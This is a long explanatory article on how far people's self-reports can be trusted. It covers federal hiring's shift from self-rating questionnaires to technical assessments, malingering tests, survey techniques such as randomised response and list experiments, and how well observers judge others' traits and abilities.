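US federal agencies have long used applicants' ratings of their own abilities in hiring, where the stakes are high. Until 2010, many agencies also judged applicants by essays about their knowledge, skills and abilities. A presidential memorandum that year removed the essays from the initial application to make applying easier. Agencies then relied much more heavily on occupational questionnaires, in which applicants rate themselves, according to *Improving Federal Hiring Through Better Assessment* (2018), a report by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which studies the civil service.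 In effect, agencies stopped asking for supporting detail just as they began to depend on the ratings.

In MSPB's sample question, applicants rate their proficiency at analysing large data sets by choosing one of four answers, ranging from never having worked with such data to being an expert whom others consult. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025), applicants often rated themselves on a five-point scale, and the agency turned the ratings into a score that helped place each applicant in a quality category such as "best qualified". The agency then chose someone from the highest category. An honest analyst who gave herself a 4 could therefore be ruled out before anyone had read her application closely.

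Officials from several agencies told MSPB that applicants rated themselves expert in every category because they had learned that any lower rating would rule them out. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the US military, rewrote its questionnaires because everyone was choosing the expert level. When all applicants give the same answer, the correlation between rating and skill cannot be calculated, because the ratings don't vary. Applicants had strong motive and opportunity to inflate their ratings, and doing so took little skill, since anyone could see which answer scored highest.

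Some agencies checked applicants' ratings of themselves. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, acknowledges in its advice page *Occupational Questionnaires* that applicants inflate their scores, and suggests notifying them about this in the job announcement. OPM adds that some agencies require staff to correct a self-rating that does not reflect the applicant's true experience. But MSPB found that many agencies lacked the resources to check, and the government's jobs website received 22 million applications in the 2015 fiscal year, up from 17.3 million two years earlier. Niskanen Center's *Beyond the checkbox* puts the share of federal jobs that relied on self-assessment at 90 per cent. Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit organisation, told Federal News Network, in *More federal hiring reforms to come*, that managers ended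 up with lists of people who said they were qualified but lacked the skills.

Congress responded with the *Chance to Compete Act of 2024*, which became law on 23 December 2024. For three years, agencies must prefer technical assessments where practicable, and after that they must use them. The Act defines these assessments as position-specific tools that let applicants demonstrate their skills, are based on an analysis of the job, and do not rely mainly on self-assessment. An agency's head can exempt a type of job for three years at a time by certifying that a technical assessment is impracticable.

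The ban on ranking by self-rating came sooner, from the executive branch. The Merit Hiring Plan, a memorandum of 29 May 2025, directed agencies to phase the practice out, and OPM's *Guidance on the Use of Self-Reported Assessments* (2026) says the ban took effect on 30 September 2025. Agencies may still rank by self-rating for seasonal work and the four lowest pay grades, or with a waiver, which OPM expects to be rare. They may also still use a questionnaire to decide whether someone meets the minimum requirements, such as holding a licence. This exception is sensible because a licence is easy to verify and the agency needs only a yes or a no. OPM also advises agencies to avoid words such as "expert" in the questions and answers they use to evaluate experience.

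Agencies have been slow to change. OPM's *Governmentwide Implementation Plan for Transition to Technical Assessments* (July 2026) reports that in January to March 2026, 34.3 per cent of job announcements open to the public under agencies' delegated authority used technical or off-the-shelf assessments. Reliance on self-assessment questionnaires alone had fallen by 16.3 percentage points. OPM's target for the 2026 fiscal year is 75 per cent of positions, up from 20 per cent in 2024. The target counts positions rather than announcements, but agencies were clearly far from it halfway through the fiscal year. OPM aims for full implementation by the end of the 2028 fiscal year, about nine months after the deadline in the Act. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans* reports that, in the meantime, agencies must use a validated technical assessment or an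 approved alternative for every external hire.

Even full adoption would not remove self-report from federal hiring, because OPM's list of technical assessments includes structured reviews of résumés and records of past accomplishments, which start from the applicant's own account. OPM's shared online tests do not rely on self-report, and in March 2026 OPM extended them from 138 to 412 types of job. But the new tests measure general abilities such as reasoning and reading, so an applicant could do well on one without having cleaned a data set. Applicants may also take such tests at home, where, as MSPB notes, someone else could help them. OPM is still developing a measure of whether agencies are hiring better people. Its current figures show only that agencies are replacing the questionnaires, and the main argument that this improves hiring is that the questionnaires worked badly.

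### Scoring low on purpose

People who claim a disability benefit or sue over an injury may gain by scoring low on a direct test. Psychologists therefore add tests of effort, also called performance validity tests.

Such a test looks difficult but is easy. In the Test of Memory Malingering, for example, a person sees fifty line drawings and then picks each one out of a pair. Most people with brain injuries get at least 45 right, so psychologists treat a lower score as a warning that the person may not be trying. This cutoff catches many more people than requiring a score below chance would. But some honest people also fail, particularly those with severe dementia, who may be unable to remember the drawings.

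How much a failed test proves also depends on the base rate, the share of all claimants who are faking, and experts disagree widely about it. American neuropsychologists surveyed for *Base Rates of Malingering and Symptom Exaggeration* (Mittenberg and colleagues, 2002) judged that about 30 per cent of their disability cases and 29 per cent of their personal injury cases involved probable malingering or exaggeration, compared with 8 per cent of ordinary medical cases. In 2009 Larrabee, Millis and Meyers proposed 40 per cent, give or take 10 points, for cases where the person stands to gain. Young argued in 2015 that the figure for disability assessments is nearer 15 per cent, give or take 15 points.

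Part of the dispute is about definitions. Someone who exaggerates a real injury counts towards the higher estimates but may not count as a malingerer under a strict definition. The evidence is also partly circular, because fakers rarely confess and researchers often identify them with the same tests whose accuracy depends on the base rate. Clinicians' opinions do not solve this problem, since nobody tells them which of their judgments were wrong.

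The disagreement matters to the person who fails. Suppose a test detects 70 per cent of fakers and wrongly fails 10 per cent of honest claimants. Fakers are then seven times as likely to fail as honest claimants, a likelihood ratio of 7. The table applies this invented test to 1,000 claimants at four base rates of faking.

| Share of claimants who are faking | Fakers who fail | Honest people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is faking |
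|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 56 | 92 | 38% |
| 15% | 105 | 85 | 55% |
| 30% | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| 40% | 280 | 60 | 82% |

An assessor who believes the 40 per cent estimate will regard a failed test as strong evidence. One who accepts 15 per cent should regard it as little better than a coin toss, and should want a second test or records of what the claimant can do at home before recommending that she lose her benefit. Neither can conclude from the failure that she is healthy, because she may have a genuine injury and have exaggerated it for fear of not being believed.

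## How do survey researchers handle answers meant to look good?

Survey researchers usually want a figure for a whole group, such as the share of adults who smoke, so they can offer people more privacy than an employer can. Even so, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of the research, concludes that misreporting on embarrassing subjects is common and depends largely on the situation, because people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment. Most of the studies below concern personality traits or behaviour, such as voting or cheating, and few concern ability.

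### Scales that measure the wish to look good

In 1953 the psychologist Allen Edwards asked one group of people how desirable various traits were and another group which of the traits they had. The more desirable a trait was, the more people claimed it, with a correlation of 0.87. Edwards then built a scale to measure how much each person tends to give the desirable answer. But he took its items from a test for mental illness, so a healthy person could score high by answering honestly.

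In 1960, Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe tried to address this problem with 33 statements about everyday conduct. Some describe good behaviour that almost nobody keeps up all the time, and others describe small faults that almost everybody has. People who claim the good behaviour and deny the faults are probably describing themselves too favourably. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* gives "I have never lied in my life" as an example of such an item.

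Delroy Paulhus argued in 1984 that social desirability scales mixed self-deception with impression management. Someone who claims never to regret a decision may well believe it, while someone who claims never to swear probably knows that is false. Paulhus found that impression management rose more than self-deception when people had to give their names, and he recommended correcting only for impression management.

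A correction lowers the self-ratings of people who score high on the scale. Suppose two applicants both say that they always check their work and have never missed a deadline, but only one is telling the truth. Both get the same high score, so the correction lowers their ratings by the same amount, which removes exaggeration from the dishonest applicant's rating but makes the honest applicant's rating less accurate. If most high scorers really are well behaved, the corrected ratings will be less accurate overall than the original ones. According to ITB Academic Tests, research suggests that such corrections often fail to improve validity and may reduce it. The overclaiming technique avoids this problem because nobody can truthfully claim to know a method that does not exist.

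### Removing the interviewer

Flattering answers are hard to detect afterwards, so researchers have put more effort into discouraging them. The simplest way is to let people fill in a questionnaire alone, so they don't have to admit anything embarrassing to another person.

Frauke Kreuter and colleagues asked university graduates about poor academic results and compared their answers with the university's grade records, which makes the study more relevant to claims of ability than most survey research. According to Höglinger and Jann's *More is not always better* (2018), graduates denied poor results most often when a human interviewer telephoned them. They denied them less often when answering a recorded voice or an online form, but misreporting remained high in both.

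Considerable misreporting can remain even without an interviewer. In *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan (2021) used self-completed surveys conducted after the 2017 elections in New Zealand and Britain, and checked the answers against official records of who voted. When asked directly, 29 per cent of non-voters in New Zealand and 26.8 per cent in London claimed to have voted. Fewer than 2 per cent of voters in either place said they had not.

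Privacy also cannot help with people who never answer. *Asking Sensitive Questions* warns that people with the most sensitive information may be the least likely to take part or to answer a particular question. If heavy drinkers throw away a survey about drinking, the results will underestimate how much people drink, even if everyone who returns it is honest.

### The bogus pipeline

In 1971, Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced a method that makes participants think a lie would be detected, rather than offering them privacy. The researcher attaches electrodes to a participant and tells him that a machine can measure his true attitudes from tiny muscle movements. To convince him, she asks a few questions whose answers she has secretly obtained beforehand, and the machine displays them correctly. She then asks the sensitive question and has him guess what the machine will show. The machine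 is fake, but a participant who believes in it has little reason to lie. Psychologists call the method the bogus pipeline because the participant wrongly thinks the researcher has direct access to his true attitudes.

Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *Twenty years of bogus pipeline research*, combined 31 studies of the bogus pipeline, a method that leads participants to believe a machine can detect their true attitudes. They found that it reliably made people give less flattering answers. The effect was larger when participants had to guess the machine's reading.

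The bogus pipeline has had mixed results in surveys of drinking and drug use. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* reports that it has generally not led adolescents to report more use, and cites a meta-analysis that found no benefit for reports of alcohol and marijuana. It also describes a later experiment in which adults admitted to more use. In another experiment, researchers randomly assigned pregnant women to either the bogus pipeline or an ordinary questionnaire. The women who thought their answers would be checked were nearly twice as likely to report drinking. Nobody tested them, so the experiment shows only that more women admitted to drinking. But pregnant women have little reason to say they drink if they don't, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

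Unlike most of the remedies here, the method can work on one named person. But it depends on a lie, and an employer who told it to every applicant would soon be found out. The honest alternative is to warn applicants about checks that will actually happen. ITB Academic Tests cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with the older estimate of 0.23. It also cautions that warnings may worry honest but self-critical candidates, and that a claim to detect all faking is false and may be legally risky.

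### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed that people might answer honestly if their answers revealed less. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its data analysts exaggerated their skills when they applied. An interviewer gives each analyst a spinner that lands on "I exaggerated" with probability p and on "I did not exaggerate" otherwise. The analyst spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether the statement it landed on is true of her. A "yes" could therefore come from an analyst who exaggerated or from one who did not.

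The interviewer cannot tell which, but the company can still work out the overall share. Call the share who exaggerated π and the share who say "yes" λ. An analyst says "yes" if she exaggerated and the spinner lands on the first statement, or if she did not exaggerate and it lands on the second. So

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives λ = (2p − 1)π + (1 − p), and solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

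π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 46 per cent of 1,000 analysts say "yes", the estimate is (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 40 per cent.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. The share of people who say "yes" has a standard error of √(λ(1 − λ)/n), which is 1.6 percentage points here. Dividing by 2p − 1, or 0.4, raises it to 3.9 points. If all 1,000 analysts had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been 1.5 points. To match that with the spinner, the company would need to ask about 6,500 people.

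The table shows what happens with other spinners if 40 per cent of 1,000 analysts exaggerated and everyone follows the instructions.

| Chance of the sensitive statement (p) | Share who say "yes" | Standard error, in percentage points | Chance that someone who says "yes" exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 7.9 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 3.9 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 2.6 | 73% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 2.0 | 86% |
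| 1 (a direct question) | 40% | 1.5 | 100% |

At p = 0.5 the answers would contain no information at all, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

The spinner is still worth using if enough people would lie when asked directly. With 1,000 analysts and p = 0.7, the two methods have the same typical error when about 9 per cent of those who exaggerated would deny it to a direct question. If a quarter would deny it, the direct question would give an estimate of about 30 per cent instead of the true 40, and asking more people would not correct the error. This comparison assumes everyone tells the truth when using the spinner. Warner acknowledged that only experience could show whether they would.

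### Do people follow the instructions?

A referendum in Mississippi gave researchers a rare chance to compare survey answers with official results. In November 2011 the state voted on whether to declare in its constitution that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that only 44 per cent of likely voters opposed the amendment, but 57.6 per cent voted against it. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later telephoned 2,655 people who had voted in 19 counties where the official "no" vote was 65.3 per cent. When asked directly, only about 30 per cent said they had voted "no", and another 19 per cent would not say or claimed not to know.

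Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried a coin-toss version of randomised response. They told people to toss a coin in private and say "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". Only people who tossed tails and had not voted "yes" should say "no", so the share of "no" answers should be about half the true share of "no" votes. Of those who answered, 31.6 per cent said "no", and doubling this gives 63 per cent. When the researchers weighted the answers and averaged the errors over the counties, the coin method overestimated the "no" vote by 4.0 percentage points, while the direct question underestimated it by 23.6.

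The privacy of the coin may not explain this impressive result. People wanted to hide a "no" vote, but the coin protected only those who said "yes". Anyone who followed the instructions and said "no" had revealed her vote. About 8 per cent also mistakenly said "no" to a practice question that everyone should have answered "yes". Of those who reported the result of their practice toss, 65 per cent said heads, so some of them probably never tossed the coin or lied about the result. Mistaken "no" answers would raise the estimate and false reports of heads would lower it, so the errors may partly have cancelled out. However, the researchers found that counties with more mistaken answers to the practice question did not have higher estimates in the real one.

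Other researchers have had less success with randomised response. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) used it to ask Americans whether they had voted, in one national telephone survey and eight online ones, and found that people were unable or unwilling to follow the procedure properly. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the telephone version was too demanding because it gave people no practice and made them keep two questions in mind at once.

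### The crosswise model

A newer version, the crosswise model, needs no coin or spinner. The researcher shows an analyst two questions, such as whether she exaggerated her skills and whether her mother's birthday falls in January or February. The analyst says only whether her two answers are the same or different. Warner's formula still applies, with λ as the share who say "the same" and p as the chance that the answer about the birthday is "yes". Neither reply is obviously a denial, so people have no clearly safe way to lie.

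Surveys that use the crosswise model usually find more bad behaviour than direct questions do. Researchers have often taken this as proof that the model works, although confused respondents could also produce a higher figure. Höglinger and Jann therefore ran an experiment in which they could tell honest confessions from false ones. They recruited 6,505 online workers and offered each a two-dollar bonus for winning a dice game. In one version, players silently predicted a roll and then reported whether they had been right. Only a sixth should have been right by chance, so the researchers could use the number who claimed to have won to estimate how many had cheated. In the other version, players had to roll a six and the computer recorded the result. The researchers later asked players whether they had reported honestly, either directly or by one of three indirect methods.

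About 25 per cent of players cheated in the prediction game, and only 10 per cent of them admitted it when asked directly. Neither of two forms of randomised response did clearly better. The crosswise model raised the share to almost 30 per cent, but it also made 10.7 per cent of the honest players appear to have cheated. In the game with recorded rolls, only about 5 per cent cheated, and roughly 70 per cent of them admitted it when asked directly, probably because they knew the researchers could check. In this game, the crosswise model made 11.9 per cent of the honest players appear to have cheated. None of the indirect methods classified people more accurately overall than the direct question did.

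Careless answers could explain this. If people choose between "the same" and "different" at random, half of them say "the same", and the formula gives an estimate of 50 per cent whatever the value of p. So if about a fifth of honest players answered at random, about 10 per cent of the whole honest group would appear to have cheated.

Supporters of the model reply that it does more than collect random answers. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, tried to separate the two effects and defend the model's validity. In an earlier experiment with 1,946 students, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked about a sensitive behaviour in road traffic and told some students to make themselves look good. The instruction badly distorted answers to a direct question but left the crosswise estimate unchanged. This suggests the model is hard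 to fake, though random answers would also be unaffected by the instruction. Researchers who use the crosswise model should therefore include a question whose true answer is known to be "no" for everyone, to see how many false confessions the model produces.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides each answer in a count. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups and gives one of them a short list of ordinary activities. The other group gets the same list with the sensitive item added. Everyone says how many of the items apply, but not which ones. Because the groups are alike on average, any difference between their average counts should come from the added item. The estimate is therefore

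share to whom the item applies = average count with the item − average count without it

Rosenfeld and colleagues used this method in Mississippi too. Their ordinary items included discussing politics with friends and paying dues to a union, and the added item was voting "yes" in the referendum. People given the longer list reported 2.106 items on average, and those given the shorter one reported 1.544. The difference is 0.562, so an estimated 56.2 per cent had voted "yes" and 43.8 per cent "no". The true "no" share was 65.3 per cent. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the "no" share from 30.7 to 57.0 per cent, because people's counts vary for many reasons unrelated to the referendum. With a different calculation for each county, the list experiment underestimated the "no" share by 14.9 points on average, which was better than the direct question but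 worse than the coin method.

Researchers have to choose the items carefully because some counts reveal a person's answer to the sensitive one. For example, someone who reports that all five items apply has admitted to it. Researchers therefore include at least one activity that nearly everyone has done and one that hardly anyone has.

Careless answers are also a problem here. Suppose some people pick a number at random. With four items, their answers will range from 0 to 4 and average 2. With five items, they will range from 0 to 5 and average 2.5. The difference of 0.5 makes it look as if the sensitive item applies to half of them, whatever the true share is.

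Kuhn and Vivyan used list experiments to measure non-voting in New Zealand and London, and used the electoral rolls to make separate estimates for voters and non-voters. Non-voters were no more honest with the list than with the direct question. In New Zealand, the list's estimate of non-voting was closer to the official rate for the whole population, at 10.2 percentage points below it, compared with 15.8 for the direct question. The list's estimate was higher because more voters appeared not to have voted, by 7.3 points in New Zealand and 6.4 in London, although the London increase could be due to chance. Overall, the list experiments classified 7 to 8 per cent fewer respondents correctly than the direct questions did.

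The list may still do better than a direct question where more people have something to hide. Kuhn and Vivyan calculate that if 7 per cent of people answer carelessly and the sensitive item applies to 9 per cent, the list is more accurate only when over 39 per cent of the people the item applies to would lie if asked directly. If the item applies to 30 per cent, the threshold falls to 12 per cent. Exaggerated skills may be closer to the 30 per cent case, since officials at several US agencies said that applicants had learned to rate themselves expert in everything.

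### Choosing between equally attractive statements

Randomised response and lists protect people who have something to admit, while forced choice makes it harder to boast. An applicant has to choose between statements such as "I notice small mistakes" and "I stay calm when plans change". If both sound equally good, her choice can't improve her image, so she may as well pick the one that fits her better.

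*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Cao and Drasgow, found that scores on forced-choice personality questionnaires were on average only 0.06 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high than when they were low. For ordinary questionnaires, Hu and Connelly found a difference of 0.59 for conscientiousness. If scores follow a bell curve, an inflation of 0.59 puts about 72 per cent of applicants above the low-stakes average, compared with about 52 per cent for an inflation of 0.06.

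The forced-choice format worked best when the statements in each set were equally desirable, but this is hard to achieve because desirability depends on the job. Someone applying to be an air traffic controller will guess that calmness matters more than charm, even if most people admire both equally. Cao and Drasgow found that scores were more inflated on traits relevant to the job. According to ITB Academic Tests, a later comparison of the two formats by Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023) suggests that people can still fake on forced-choice questionnaires but generally do so less. Even when scores shift only slightly on average, the ranking of applicants may still be inaccurate.

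Scoring creates another difficulty. Suppose the questionnaire has ten pairs, and each choice gives a point either to carefulness or to calmness. Everyone gets ten points in total. A person who is exceptionally careful and calm may score five on each, and so may a person who is neither. The scores show which trait is stronger in each person, but not which person has more of either trait. Test developers can use statistical models to produce scores that can be compared between people, and Cao and Drasgow found that questionnaires scored this way were harder to fake. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, still conclude that many remedies for faking involve practical or psychometric trade-offs.

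This limitation matters more for ability. An employer who makes an analyst choose between "I write reliable code" and "I explain results clearly" may learn which she does better, but he will not learn whether she does either well enough for the job. The evidence that forced choice reduces inflation also comes from questionnaires about traits, not abilities.

### Checking answers against records and biological tests

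Researchers can look up the answer instead of relying on people's honesty. Kuhn and Vivyan's team had to inspect the London rolls by hand at local authority offices, so they limited that survey to Londoners. They could determine whether a person had voted for nearly all the New Zealanders, because that sample was drawn from the electoral rolls, but they could not do so for nearly a fifth of the Londoners.

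For smoking, researchers can test blood, saliva or urine for cotinine, a substance that the body makes from nicotine. A review cited in *Underestimation of Self-Reported Smoking Prevalence in Korean Adolescents* found that self-reported smoking rates differed from the rates shown by tests by 1 to 47 percentage points, depending on the people and the survey method. *A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia* found that people in the country of Georgia, especially women, under-reported smoking. But *Assessing tobacco use in Swedish young adults from self-report and urinary cotinine* found little under-reporting of tobacco use among young adults of either sex. Researchers therefore cannot apply a correction from one country to another.

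The tests can be wrong too. A non-smoker who lives with a smoker may test positive, and someone who smokes only at weekends may test negative a few days later. People can also decline to be tested. In Georgia, only 46 per cent of participants gave a sample. Of those who did not, 31 per cent described themselves as smokers, compared with 26 per cent of those who did.

Records are also the most useful of these remedies for employers, who can check an individual's claim against them. But while an electoral roll records exactly what the researcher wants to know, a degree certificate is only indirect evidence of skill.

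### Why randomised response and lists cannot vet one applicant

Suppose the employer hands the spinner to a single applicant, with p set at 0.7, and she says "yes". The chance of this answer was 70 per cent if she exaggerated and 30 per cent if she did not, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.3. If 40 per cent of applicants exaggerate, her "yes" raises the chance that she did so to 61 per cent, and a "no" would have lowered it to 22 per cent. Neither answer would justify a decision about her. The employer could learn more by raising p or having her spin many times, but either change would take away the privacy that was supposed to make her honest. She would also have good reason to ignore the spinner and say "no", since the employer might reject her for a "yes".

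The employer learns even less about her from a list experiment. If she says that three of the five items apply, he does not know which three. The estimate comes from the difference between two groups' average counts, so it cannot be made from one applicant's count.

The employer could still use either method on a large group, provided that people trusted him not to identify them. If he learned that about 40 per cent of past applicants had exaggerated, he would know how sceptical to be of the next self-rating. To find out whether this applicant exaggerated, he would have to check her records, ask someone who has worked with her, or give her the sales file and two hours to work on it.

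## What can an observer see that the person cannot or will not say?

A former colleague may know things about the applicant that she does not know herself or would rather not mention. For example, he may have corrected errors in her forecasts without telling her. But he saw only some of her work, and he may like her or have his own reasons to praise or criticise her. As with faking, most of the research on observers concerns personality traits. The main exceptions are studies in which teachers, supervisors or relatives of people with dementia judge what someone can do.

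### How an observer reaches an accurate judgment

In 1995 David Funder proposed the realistic accuracy model, which divides an accurate judgment into four steps. The person must do something relevant to the quality being judged, where the observer can see it. The observer must then notice it and interpret it correctly. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, stress that a judgment can be accurate only if all four steps succeed. If each step succeeded independently four times in five, all four would succeed only 41 per cent of the time.

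Suppose the employer asks the colleague whether the applicant writes good code. Her old job may have consisted of filling in templates, which wouldn't have shown whether she could. Even if she wrote code every day, he may never have looked at it. If he did look, he may have missed a clever shortcut, or mistaken length and complexity for skill when a better analyst would have written half as much.

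Suppose a referee read a job candidate's finished code every week but never saw the messages in which a senior analyst told her how to fix it. He would sincerely credit her with the analyst's skill, and urging him to be honest would not help. The employer would learn more by asking whether he watched her work or saw only the result.

Observers usually judge better when they have seen more. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* describes an experiment in which Melinda Blackman and Funder had people watch videotaped conversations and then describe one of the speakers. After 30 minutes of watching, their descriptions correlated with the speaker's self-description at 0.27, compared with 0.21 after five minutes. But watching longer hardly changed how well the observers agreed with one another (0.26 against 0.24). Funder's explanation is that first impressions come from stereotypes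 that most people share, so observers can agree from the start and be largely wrong.

Some people are also easier to judge than others. Lauren Human and Jeremy Biesanz studied 380 people and found that accuracy varied much more with the person being judged than with the judge. The easiest people to judge behave consistently in different settings. If an analyst's work is excellent one month and careless the next, two honest colleagues may give conflicting reports of her.

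### What people know about themselves and what others know better

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model. It predicts that people judge themselves more accurately than others judge them on qualities that others cannot easily see, such as anxiety. Others should be more accurate on qualities that people badly want to have or to lack, such as intelligence or rudeness, because it is hard to be objective about such qualities in oneself. Both should be equally accurate on qualities that are visible but fairly neutral, such as talkativeness.

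WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) reports that Vazire tested the model by giving 165 volunteers a range of tasks. Luan, Poorthuis and colleagues (2019) report in *Unique predictive power of other‐rated personality* that the volunteers' own ratings best predicted anxiety and their friends' ratings best predicted creativity. The two sets of ratings predicted talkativeness equally well.

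The results for intelligence are the most relevant to claims of ability. In *Knowing Others and Being Known*, Vazire writes that friends and relatives often rated people more generously than the people rated themselves, but still gave the highest ratings to the cleverest. People's own ratings were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and were almost unrelated to their actual intelligence. As with the five invented job applicants, a ranking survives if everyone is overrated by the same amount, but not if the errors vary from person to person. The evidence as a whole is more favorable to self-ratings than Vazire's result, since the two meta-analyses of self-rated intelligence found correlations of 0.30 and 0.33 with test scores.

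Friends may not be good judges of intelligence either. In a reply to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire wrote that strangers and even friends struggle to detect intelligence, and that very close others are probably the best judges. Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, collected 1,554 informant reports on 921 people. Informants who described the same person agreed moderately about personality traits (correlations of 0.29 to 0.35) but did not agree significantly about intelligence. An employer should therefore ask the colleague about particular pieces of work rather than how clever the applicant is.

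We can also use the model to choose which questions to ask each of them. The applicant knows how much help she received and whether she understood the method or copied it. The colleague is probably the better judge of how her code compares with other analysts' code, because he has less need to think well of it. But the model is about what people know, and someone who wants a job may not admit that she had help.

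### How closeness affects agreement

Connelly and Ones pooled 263 samples with about 44,000 people to find out how well observers judge personality. Two observers' ratings of the same person correlated at between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the trait. Ratings of performance and abilities are considerably more consistent, with correlations of about 0.52 to 0.85 between raters, so two colleagues should agree more about the applicant's work than about her character. Even a rating of her work, though, depends a good deal on who gives it.

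They also compared observers' ratings with people's ratings of themselves. The table gives the average correlations for a single observer.

| Observer | Extraversion | Emotional stability | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Friend | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Person who shares a home | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Work colleague | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Stranger | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

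Work colleagues see each other for most of the week, but they agreed with people's self-ratings only slightly better than strangers did. Parents, who have usually known a person longest, agreed less well than spouses. Connelly and Ones conclude that closeness matters more than time spent together, since people confide their doubts to a spouse rather than a colleague. Closeness made less difference for extraversion, which anyone can see.

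An earlier, smaller meta-analysis by Connolly, Kavanagh and Viswesvaran (2007) also found that close relatives' ratings agreed most with self-ratings, followed by peers' and then strangers'. After correction for measurement error, strangers' ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.39 for extraversion but at about zero for agreeableness.

### Observers predict performance better than self-ratings do

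Agreement with a self-rating is a poor test of an observer if the self-rating is wrong. So Connelly and Ones also examined how well each kind of rating predicted grades and job performance. They left out studies in which the same supervisor rated both a worker's personality and performance, because the supervisor's general opinion of the worker would have affected both ratings. The table gives correlations corrected for errors in measuring performance. The correlations between self-ratings and grades come from two earlier meta-analyses.

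| Trait | Job performance, observer | Job performance, self | Grades, observer | Grades, self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Emotional stability | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.22 and 0.00 |
| Openness | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.14 and 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.08 and −0.02 |

If an employer hired the quarter of applicants whom a colleague rated most conscientious, about 38 of every 100 would be top-quarter performers, compared with about 33 if it used self-ratings. Adding the self-rating to the colleague's rating would raise the correlation with performance only from 0.29 to 0.31.

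These results are less secure than they look. The figures for observers and job performance come from six or seven samples with fewer than 1,200 people, while those for self-ratings come from well over a hundred samples of different people. Connelly and Ones also did not compare ratings that observers gave for research with ratings used to make decisions. A colleague's ratings might predict performance less well if he knows they will decide whether a friend gets a job.

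It is also unclear why observers do better. It may be because they aren't rating themselves and so have no wish to look good. If that were the whole explanation, they should also have been better at predicting what impression a person would make on strangers, but they were not. It may also be because colleagues see how someone behaves at work, while people think about their whole lives when they rate themselves. A study of 97 people found that ratings by friends from outside work also predicted job performance better than self-ratings did, but the study was too small to rule this explanation out.

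Luan and colleagues tested observers over a much longer period, following 186 German children from age 12 to 29. Parents and a best friend described each child at 12, and parents did so again at 17. These descriptions helped to predict education, income and other outcomes at 29, beyond what the children's own descriptions predicted, even though the participants reported the outcomes themselves, which should have favoured their self-ratings. The result also suggests that Vazire was too harsh when, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Who knows you best?*, she called parents' ratings useless because every parent thinks their child is brilliant.

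### Why people do not seem to flatter themselves in research

On average, people describe their own personalities about as favourably as others do, which suggests that they don't generally flatter themselves. In *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly (2019) compared self-ratings with ratings by others across 152 samples with 33,033 people and found an average difference of only −0.038 standard deviations. They found a moderate gap only when strangers did the rating, and they interpret this as a sign that people are critical of those they do not know.

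This is consistent with the finding that applicants inflate their trait ratings by about half a standard deviation. Most people who complete a personality questionnaire for a researcher gain nothing from a flattering answer. Suppose the applicant rates her carefulness at 7 out of 10 in an anonymous study, and her colleague also gives her 7. She may still write 8 on the application form. Kim and colleagues compared ratings like the two 7s, while research on faking measures the increase from 7 to 8.

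Even when people describe their unattractive qualities in research settings, observers partly agree with them. In *Assessing the dark personality traits with observer reports*, Rico-Bordera, Pineda and colleagues combined 24 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Self-ratings correlated with observers' ratings at 0.41 to 0.47, at least as high as for most ordinary traits. Job applicants would presumably be less open about being manipulative.

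An average difference of zero also doesn't prove the ratings are accurate. People generally choose friends they admire, so a friend's rating may be as inflated as the self-rating. Kim and colleagues' result can therefore fit with the better-than-average effect, since people may rate their friends above a typical peer too.

### How well teachers and supervisors judge ability

Teachers provide some of the best evidence that observers can judge ability, because researchers can compare their judgments with test scores. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller combined 75 studies in 2012 and found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgments and students' results. That is more than twice the average of 0.29 that Zell and Krizan found for self-ratings of ability. Teachers have every advantage in Funder's model, since they set tasks that reveal the skill, mark the answers and know what other students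 of the same age can do.

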